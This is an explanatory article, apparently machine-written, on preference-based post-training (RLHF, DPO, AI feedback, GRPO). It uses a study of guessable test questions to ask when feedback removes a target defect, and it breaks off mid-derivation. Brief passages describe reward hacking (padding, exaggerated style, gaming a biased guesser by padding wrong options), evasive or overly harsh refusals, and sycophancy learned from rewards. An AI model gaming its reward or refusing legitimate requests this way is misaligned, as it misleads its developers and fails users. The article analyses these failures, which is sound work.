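# Human and model feedback for instruction-tuned language models, and when it fixes the intended defect

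## How judgements of outputs become training

Developers improve chat assistants largely by collecting judgements of what the models write and training on those judgements. People supply some of them, and other language models now supply many. This tends to make assistants better overall, at least in the judges' view, but it is much less clear when it removes a particular fault that developers set out to fix, the *target defect*. In a 2024 case, models wrote reading-comprehension questions whose answers readers could guess without the text, and human quality ratings did not reflect the problem. To understand how that can happen, we need to know how judgements are used to change a model.

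### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model is fluent but not much use as an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a French prompt asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more story assignments, which would be a reasonable continuation of a page of writing exercises.

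The obvious fix is to have people write good responses to thousands of prompts and train the model to reproduce them. This is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and a model that follows requests because of such training is called an *instruction-tuned model*. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good responses are expensive to write and that qualities like tone or safety rarely have a single correct response to copy. They add that someone who would struggle to write an ideal answer can often tell which of two answers is better.

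*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies on that last observation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF, the score comes from a second model that developers have trained on human choices.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Suppose a prompt contains a passage about the tea trade and asks for one multiple-choice question on it. Developers sample two questions from the instruction-tuned model and show both to a paid labeller, who marks the better one. This mark, called a *preference comparison*, records which question the labeller chose but not why. The labeller may have preferred its wording, its difficulty or the plausibility of its wrong options.

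Thousands of these marks go into fitting a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers usually make one from a language model by removing the layer that predicts tokens and attaching a layer that gives a score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

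Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two outputs, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first output scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the first should be preferred in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Fitting adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ is the loser's. If two questions score 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeller picked the one that scored 2 and 1.31 when the labeller picked the other. In the second case, the adjustment raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

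The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a score means nothing by itself, and an output with a serious fault can score well if the outputs it beat were worse. The formula also uses the same scale for every labeller. Liu and colleagues consider this a weakness because labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and a reward model that ignores these differences can be biased.

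### Training against the score

The language model now writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Developers add a brake, so the quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

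The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an output, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that output.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model as it was before this stage.
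- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, so the first term inside the large brackets is the average score of what the model writes.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over outputs that the new model writes, and it is zero when the two models behave identically.
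- $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs.

If the new model writes an output 20 times as often as the reference model did, that output loses about 0.3 from its score when $\beta = 0.1$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty that limits how far training moves the language model. The reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that people want, and training pushes the language model towards high-scoring outputs, including some that the reward model has scored highly by mistake. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data and still fail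 during training, because the language model moves towards outputs that were rare or absent in those data. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the proxy reward without a rise in the quality it stands for. Typical symptoms are padding, repetition and an exaggerated style.

The objective has an exact solution, which is worth knowing even though nobody can compute it directly for a real language model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

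The ideal trained model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If one output scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If two outputs have equal scores, their relative odds stay the same.

Early RLHF systems mostly used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that samples outputs from the model, compares their scores with those predicted by a separate network, and limits how much each update can change the model.

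### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, combined all of these steps. Ouyang and colleagues described it in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for another set of 33,000. To save effort, each labeller ranked between four and nine outputs at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. PPO training then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

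Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Labellers who had not contributed to the training data had similar preferences. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

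In Ouyang and colleagues' study, training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models fitted to some groups of labellers correctly predicted the choices of another group 70% of the time. The language models were therefore trained to score well on an imperfect prediction of which output an individual labeller would prefer.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF in this form needs several networks in memory at once and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

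The trick is to read the exact solution backwards. If the ideal model is the reference model reweighted by the score, then one can recover the score from the two models: it equals $\beta \log(\pi^* / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute straight from the comparisons:

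$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

averaged over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected output, in both cases relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters, because a cruder version without it could make the language model degenerate.

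At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, so the implied chance that the preferred output wins is 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied chance rises only to 0.53, so training continues to increase the preferred output's ratio relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, it can fall while both outputs become less likely, provided the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor.

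In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions and learns from the same information in the comparisons. If the labellers' choices don't reflect a fault, removing the reward model won't supply the missing information.

### When a model does the judging

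The mathematics does not require a human labeller. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. A language model that compares, scores or checks outputs is called a *judge model*. The two main forms of RLAIF differ in what the judge bases its judgements on.

In one form the judge works from written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this form at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful without any human labels for harm. They began with a helpful model that also complied with harmful requests. For example, it recommended an app when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They had the model criticise its own answer using a principle, rewrite the answer to address the criticism, and repeat both steps with further principles drawn at random from a list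 of 16. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

Next, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers to prompts that people or models had written to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles for comparing answers. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the judge's probabilities for options A and B as the label, so a judge leaning 60 to 40 produced a 60–40 label. This yielded about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. They added 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the combined data, and continued as in RLHF. Only the harmlessness half of Constitutional AI was therefore trained without human feedback, although people often describe the whole method that way.

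In the other form the judge compares outputs directly, guided by little more than a description of the task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave an off-the-shelf model a text and two candidate summaries and measured the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the better one. Judge models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also tested *direct RLAIF*, which has no reward model. The judge rates each output from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming out of date. An ordinary reward model is trained on outputs of the original language model, and as training changes that model, its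 new outputs look less and less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

Model feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper than human feedback. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts the price of a human preference judgement in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and a model's at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while model-made preference data have low noise and high bias. This matters when trying to fix a specific defect, because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not correct for errors that a judge model makes consistently.

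### Rubrics, checkable answers and GRPO

"Which is better?" is a vague question, and two newer kinds of signal replace it with more definite ones.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the results to give a score. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. It has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles (clear organisation, no irrelevant detail). Unlike a bare comparison, a rubric can name a defect outright, but somebody has to think of the defect first, and the judge has to be able to spot it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method's strong dependence on judge quality as its drawback, and *PaperGym* (2026) adds that the model in training can exploit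 whatever the judge misses.

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training on such signals *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It is less affected by noise in judges' opinions, but a model may rarely pass on hard problems, which leaves it little to learn from. RLVR also covers only what a program can check. Liu and colleagues treat it as a complement to RLHF because no test suite measures helpfulness or tone.

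Both signals are often used with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs an extra network to estimate the model's expected reward on a prompt. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, and uses their average reward as the estimate. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives each output's *advantage* as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all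 eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the group's rewards don't make any of the outputs more or less likely. Nor do the rewards train the model away from a fault that every output in the group shares.

### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

*Post-training*, the usual name for everything that happens after the initial training on text, has become much more elaborate than InstructGPT's three steps. According to *PaperGym*, verifiable rewards are now the dominant approach for reasoning. Lambert reports that stronger models write most of the example responses for fine-tuning. Academic studies find that model-made comparisons do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Written principles are also still in use. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it directly in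 training, including to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives a fairly complete public account of a current recipe. DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each domain by fine-tuning and then GRPO. Simple rules or test cases supplied the reward where answers were easy to check. For everything else, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, with a judge that follows rubrics. The language model itself is the judge, and training improves its judging and writing together, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes its own answers and training pulls its token probabilities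 towards those of the relevant specialist.

DeepSeek's engineers describe the resulting scores as highly robust, but the arrangement relies heavily on one model. If that model cannot detect a certain fault in its own writing, the judge meant to penalise the fault may well miss it too, and distillation will pass on whatever the specialists learned.

### Three tests

A claim that feedback fixed a defect can be wrong in several ways, so it helps to ask three questions about every piece of evidence: whether the signal registers the target defect, whether training reduces the defect on an independent measure, and whether anything else gets worse. InstructGPT and Constitutional AI are old enough and well enough documented to apply these questions to.

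A signal registers a defect if it favours an output without the defect over an otherwise similar output with it. A signal can fail by showing no preference, or by favouring the defective output. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so labellers may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to reward it too. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and its assistant became evasive. More comparisons of the same kind would have made both faults worse.

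An independent measure is one that did not supply the reward. A higher score from the reward model therefore does not count, and a higher preference rate from the same labellers is weak evidence if the question is whether they notice the defect. InstructGPT's results on other measures were mixed, which the preference rate alone would not have shown. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This measures the defect directly but relies on the project's own labellers to spot it. On TruthfulQA, an outside set of questions that invite false answers, the paper's introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvement small but significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3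 of the same size. Social bias did not improve on either of two outside benchmarks, and when instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored as more biased by the same metric.

Training against a reward can have side effects. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against theirs produced a model that could be overly harsh about harmful requests, or that added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an *alignment tax*. They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. Raising $\beta$ to hold the model closer to where it started worked less well. It reduced the reward considerably, and scores on two of the reading benchmarks never fully recovered.

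## A measured case: test questions whose answers can be guessed

A reading-comprehension question is meant to test whether someone has understood a text. If people can answer it without the text, it fails to do so, even if it is well written. Säuberli and Clematide (2024) measured to what extent questions from two language models have this fault in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*. Their study is small, but the same six people judged the same questions in two ways, and only one of these revealed the fault.

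### Answering with and without the text

Säuberli and Clematide took 50 texts from a free online German course by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The texts are simplified news articles for intermediate learners, about 330 tokens long on average, and the course's authors supply three multiple-choice questions with each. The researchers asked two instruction-tuned models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, for three more questions per text. Each new question needed three answer options, any number of which could be correct.

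The researchers also prompted the models to write wrong options that would seem plausible to someone who had not read the text, which was meant to prevent the fault they measured. They did not test a prompt without this instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped.

Six volunteers, all native German speakers and either students or recent graduates, worked through ten of the texts. For each text, they first saw three questions from one source (the course authors, GPT-4 or Llama 2) and guessed whether each option was correct. They saw only one source's questions at this stage because questions from different sources were often nearly the same, and the options in one could reveal the answer to another. Then they received the text with the questions from all three sources, answered them all, and rated each question from 1 (unusable) to 5 (perfect).

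The share of correct responses with the text is a question's *answerability*, and the share without it is its *guessability*. The difference between them is what Säuberli and Clematide call *text informativity*:

$$\text{text informativity} = \text{answerability} - \text{guessability}$$

Suppose 20 readers each judge the three options of one question, which makes 60 judgements. With the text they get 57 right, so answerability is 0.95. Without it they get 42 right, so guessability is 0.70. Text informativity is the difference, 0.25, so the text raised accuracy by 25 percentage points.

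Readers judge each option separately, so random guessing gives an average accuracy of 0.5. A question scores 0.5 if everyone answers it perfectly with the text and at chance level without it. It can score higher only if its options mislead people who guess. However, readers can beat random guessing without considering the content. If one option is correct and two are wrong, marking all three as wrong gives an accuracy of 0.67.

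Säuberli and Clematide also had GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the questions for all 50 texts, with and without the text. The table gives text informativity for each combination, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Questions from | People answering | GPT-4 answering | Llama 2 answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course authors | 0.294 (0.220–0.367) | 0.267 (0.219–0.316) | 0.216 (0.161–0.272) |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 (0.193–0.328) | 0.227 (0.187–0.269) | 0.253 (0.204–0.302) |
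| Llama 2 | 0.187 (0.115–0.262) | 0.129 (0.082–0.178) | 0.160 (0.109–0.213) |

When people answered the questions, GPT-4's did nearly as well as the course authors', and the intervals overlap so much that the gap could easily be due to chance. Llama 2's questions did worse, though the intervals still overlap a little.

These figures make GPT-4's questions look harder to guess than they were, because guessability is subtracted from answerability, and the questions' high answerability offset much of their high guessability. For people and both models, the course authors' questions were the hardest to guess, and GPT-4's were the easiest to answer with the text.

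### What the ratings rewarded

Each annotator rated 30 questions from each writer, which gives 180 ratings per writer. GPT-4's questions had the highest average rating and received 84 perfect scores, considerably more than the course authors' or Llama 2's. Llama 2's questions had the lowest average and received 11 ratings of "unusable".

Säuberli and Clematide then grouped the questions by rating and looked at how accurately people had answered them. Questions with higher ratings tended to be more answerable, but the researchers found no clear relation between ratings and guessability. With six people and ten texts, they could have missed a weak relation. Still, the questions people liked best came from a writer whose answers people could often guess.

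The rating screen listed five criteria for annotators, including that a question should be answerable only after reading the text. The other four were relevance to the text, grammar and clarity, an unambiguous answer, and no need for outside knowledge. Annotators could weigh the five as they liked, and Säuberli and Clematide infer that they put answerability first.

The set-up probably also made guessability hard to rate. Annotators rated the questions with the text in front of them, when they already knew the answers, and each had tried to guess only about a third of the questions. A guessable question is also harder to notice than an unanswerable one, because it feels easy instead of leaving the reader stuck.

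Säuberli and Clematide argued that guessability is straightforward to measure with people or models, and that developers could reduce it by using the measurements in reinforcement learning from human or model feedback. They cited InstructGPT and Constitutional AI as precedents and suggested text informativity as a reward, but did not train a question-writing model themselves. Earlier researchers had used similar methods to make generated questions more answerable.

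Either of the things the annotators supplied could be called "human feedback". Developers following the InstructGPT recipe would normally collect overall judgements of quality. If developers had turned these judgements into preference comparisons, GPT-4's questions would have tended to beat the course authors', which were harder to guess. A reward model fitted to those comparisons would have learned to favour answerable questions. It would probably not have learned to penalise guessable ones, and might even have favoured them, since GPT-4's questions tended to be both answerable and guessable.

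Guessing accuracy works differently because nobody has to notice the fault or be bothered by it. When someone picks the right answer without the text, that response is evidence of the fault. The proposal makes sense only if guessing accuracy is the feedback developers train on.

### Knowledge and wording

According to Säuberli and Clematide, people could guess answers mainly because the questions concerned widely known facts. GPT-4 generated a question about what the name "Carnival" means in Latin, which some readers already know. For an article about Yemen's national football team, it generated a question about why matches could no longer take place in the country. The options were the civil war, ruined stadiums, and a mass departure of players, and anyone who follows the news would choose the war.

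The course authors wrote some guessable questions too, including one about the Roman festival of Saturnalia. But for most texts they also asked at least one question about the text itself, such as what it was mainly about or what a person in it had said. Such questions can have several plausible answers, and readers need the text to tell which are right. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote fewer questions of this kind.

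Knowledge is only part of the explanation. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ruled it out by having 13 models write four-option questions about made-up concepts in subjects from physics to religion. A model either wrote the question directly or first wrote a paragraph explaining the concept and then based a question on it. Models then answered one another's questions without seeing the paragraphs.

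When the models gave an answer, they matched the intended one 54% of the time on the direct questions and 86% of the time on those based on a paragraph, compared with 25% expected by chance. There was no fact to recall, so something in the questions and options must have pointed to the answer.

Length was one clue, since for most of the models the correct option was the longest of the four in more than half of the paragraph-based questions. Always choosing the longest option would still score well below 86%, and Zhou and colleagues found no simple rule that would reach that score. They also found that when a model wrote several questions in a row, the later ones were easier to guess. The researchers tried 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models, so the clues the models used were mostly not obvious to people.

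Teachers do run into the obvious kind. An, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, generated quiz questions for two data-science courses, mainly with Google's Gemini models. Their prompt told the model to avoid phrasing that gave away the answer and to make all options plausible and grammatically parallel. About two-thirds of the questions still failed to meet their objectives. They list 12 kinds of problem without counting them, so the share that was guessable is unknown, but the examples are vivid:

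- One question asked for the name of an engine described in a section called "What is Spark?", and "Spark" was an option.
- Another had three wrong options of three to five words each and a correct one of 36 words.
- In a third, every wrong option contained a "do not", an "avoid" or a "never", and the correct one had no negation.

Readers may also be able to guess an answer when two options contradict each other, because ruling out one can let them accept the other without reading the text. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026) gives a question with this fault 2 out of 3 for validity, on the grounds that the fault lowers quality but is not critical. An overall score built on that scale would penalise the fault only mildly.

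A less visible clue is how much people have written about each option. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) searched Wikipedia for passages related to a question's options, without using the question itself. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and chose the option with the most passages. On exam and science questions with human-written wrong options, this beat chance by 0.9 to 9 percentage points, depending on the question set. When Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote the wrong options, the gain reached 14 points, though in one case it vanished. When Google's Gemma 4 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote them, the method did about as well as chance or worse. How well this method works therefore depends on which model writes the wrong options, and a newer model does not necessarily repeat an older one's giveaways.

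### Newer models, with only the options to go on

Several later studies withhold more than Säuberli and Clematide did, hiding even the question and showing a model only the options. This harsher test catches clues in the options that someone who could read the question would also have.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version for which GPT-4 Turbo supplied extra wrong options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. It scored 61% on a replication of MMLU for which a model wrote all the questions and options from documents.

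Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the problem worse. The results are consistent with this, but the test sets differ in other ways too. Fine-tuning also lets a model pick up regularities that no human test-taker would have the chance to learn. Without fine-tuning, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro, still more than double the chance rate.

One likely cause is that right and wrong options often come from different sources. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, give the example of HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday events with human-written correct answers and model-written wrong ones. It had the highest known accuracy for answers chosen from the options alone. They recommend that one writer produce all the options by the same method. That may help, but in Zhou and colleagues'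 experiment the answers were still guessable even though a single model wrote each question and all four of its options. Even with one writer, the correct option restates something in the paragraph, while the wrong ones have to be made up.

Some success from options alone may reflect knowledge and reasoning, which is less worrying than reliance on shallow cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 recent models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. When the researchers read the models' written reasoning, they found some shallow strategies, like choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or inferred the missing question. On ARC, when models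 inferred the question and answered correctly, they had reconstructed the original question 83% of the time. The written reasoning may not faithfully show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests for this distinction. Three models see only the answer options, vote on the answer and guess the question. The test counts a shortcut only if they get the answer right and the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, models could solve 83% of questions from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

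That defence works for a science exam, where recalling facts and eliminating false statements are among the skills being tested. It is much weaker for a reading test. Someone who already knows why Yemen has no football matches can answer the question without reading the article, so a correct answer doesn't show whether they read it. A shortcut detector designed for knowledge exams would therefore miss the cause of guessability that Säuberli and Clematide found most often.

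*BenchMarker* also found that repairing questions can introduce new flaws. The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro lowered models' scores, as intended, but the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17%, and the share with "wrong" options that were correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer was "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to rewrite flawed TruthfulQA questions and told them what the flaws were. Between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error. These percentages are estimates, because they come from judge models that agree only moderately with people.

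### Guessing accuracy as a reward

Guessing accuracy can detect the fault, but using it as a reward has difficulties, the first of which is noise. Säuberli and Clematide measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa was 0.683 when annotators had the text and 0.136 when they didn't. Without the text, two of the six annotators had an average kappa of zero with the others.

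The low figure is partly good news, because people's guesses should vary when a question contains no clues and concerns nothing familiar. For training, though, one person's success at guessing is a poor predictor of whether the next person will succeed. The figure is also uncertain, because each annotator guessed on only a third of the questions.

Reinforcement learning would need a score for each question. On average, two people guessed at each question in the study, giving about six judgements for a three-option question. If those judgements were independent and the true guessability was 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2, which is nearly as large as the average text informativity of any of the three writers' questions. Säuberli and Clematide report scores only for whole sets of questions, and they say that a single model answering in place of people cannot give a usable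 score for one question either. They suggest using several models or varying the prompts.

*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember long case files, uses a simple rule of this kind. Three models try each question without the file and may abstain. A question counts as guessable if at least two of them give the correct answer, and 190 of the 1,604 questions did. The rule classifies every question, and researchers can use it to filter a question set. It would be a coarse training reward because it treats a question the same whether one model guesses correctly or none does.

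Adding guessers doesn't help if they all differ from the intended readers in the same way. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for people. Its guesses agreed with people's guesses about as well as people agreed with each other, although it was more accurate both with and without the text. Llama 2, by contrast, was so biased towards calling options correct that, in the guessing test, the researchers had to count anything below about 98% probability as a "no".

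Newer models can be much worse substitutes for human reviewers. In *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) had models write wine questions from verified facts, then checked which ones could be solved without the source fact. On a sample for human review, a person solved about 12%. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models put the share at about 83%, and its verdicts agreed with the person's hardly better than chance (kappa 0.007). Khudov attributes this to how much the models had learned about wine in training.

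Subtracting guessability from answerability can't correct for a gap that size. If a model already answers 95% of questions correctly without the text, the text can raise its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. A question writer trained against such a guesser would do best by asking about increasingly obscure details, whether or not they matter to understanding the passage.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text favor longer answer options, often despite what the image shows. If a text-only guesser has the same bias, a question writer could make it fail more often by padding a wrong option. This would lower the question's measured guessability without making the question much harder for a person.

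Rewarding low guessability alone would be a poor target, because a wrong answer key also lowers guessability. For example, Llama 2 wrote a question about a musicologist's view of sexist song lyrics and marked as correct an option that the text did not support. People who guess sensibly get such a question wrong, which makes it look hard to guess. Text informativity guards against this, because people who have read the text also get the question wrong.

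But text informativity subtracts guessability from answerability, which brings back the problem that made GPT-4 look better than it was. A question with an answerability of 0.95 and a guessability of 0.70 scores 0.25, and so does one with 0.80 and 0.55. A model can raise its reward by writing clearer questions without making their answers harder to guess. Anyone training on text informativity to fix guessable questions would need to track answerability and guessability separately.

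Säuberli and Clematide note that their metric doesn't detect questions whose correct option repeats the text's own wording. A reader can answer these by finding the matching phrase, without understanding the text. Guessability stays low because people without the text have no phrase to match, while almost everyone with the text answers correctly. The question therefore gets a nearly perfect score, although it tests little more than the ability to search a page. Copying a sentence is also easy for a language model to learn. Säuberli and Clematide suggest string matching to catch the most obvious cases, and a developer would want that check in place before training started.

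## Theory: when raising a reward lowers a defect

Säuberli and Clematide proposed a reward but did not train a model on it, so their study doesn't show whether the training would have worked. Fairly simple mathematics gives a provisional answer. The result depends on whether, among the outputs the model already writes, those with the defect score higher or lower than the others.

### The covariance condition

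The condition follows from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty. It helps to write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\eta$ means a harder push towards high scores:

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z_\eta(x)}$$

Here $Z_\eta(x)$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the reference model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof that no other model does as well. For any candidate model $\pi$, the quantity that training maximises equals

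$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\eta - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\eta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second subtracts something unless $\pi$ is identical to $\pi_\eta$.

Now let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an output has the target defect and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ is the defect's rate, and in the ideal trained model it equals

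$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\,g\, e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\,e^{\eta r}]}$$

To see how the rate changes as the push gets harder, differentiate with respect to $\eta$. Each exponential brings down a factor of $r$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(g, r)$$

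A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result for any bounded property of an output. For a yes-or-no defect it takes an even simpler form:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

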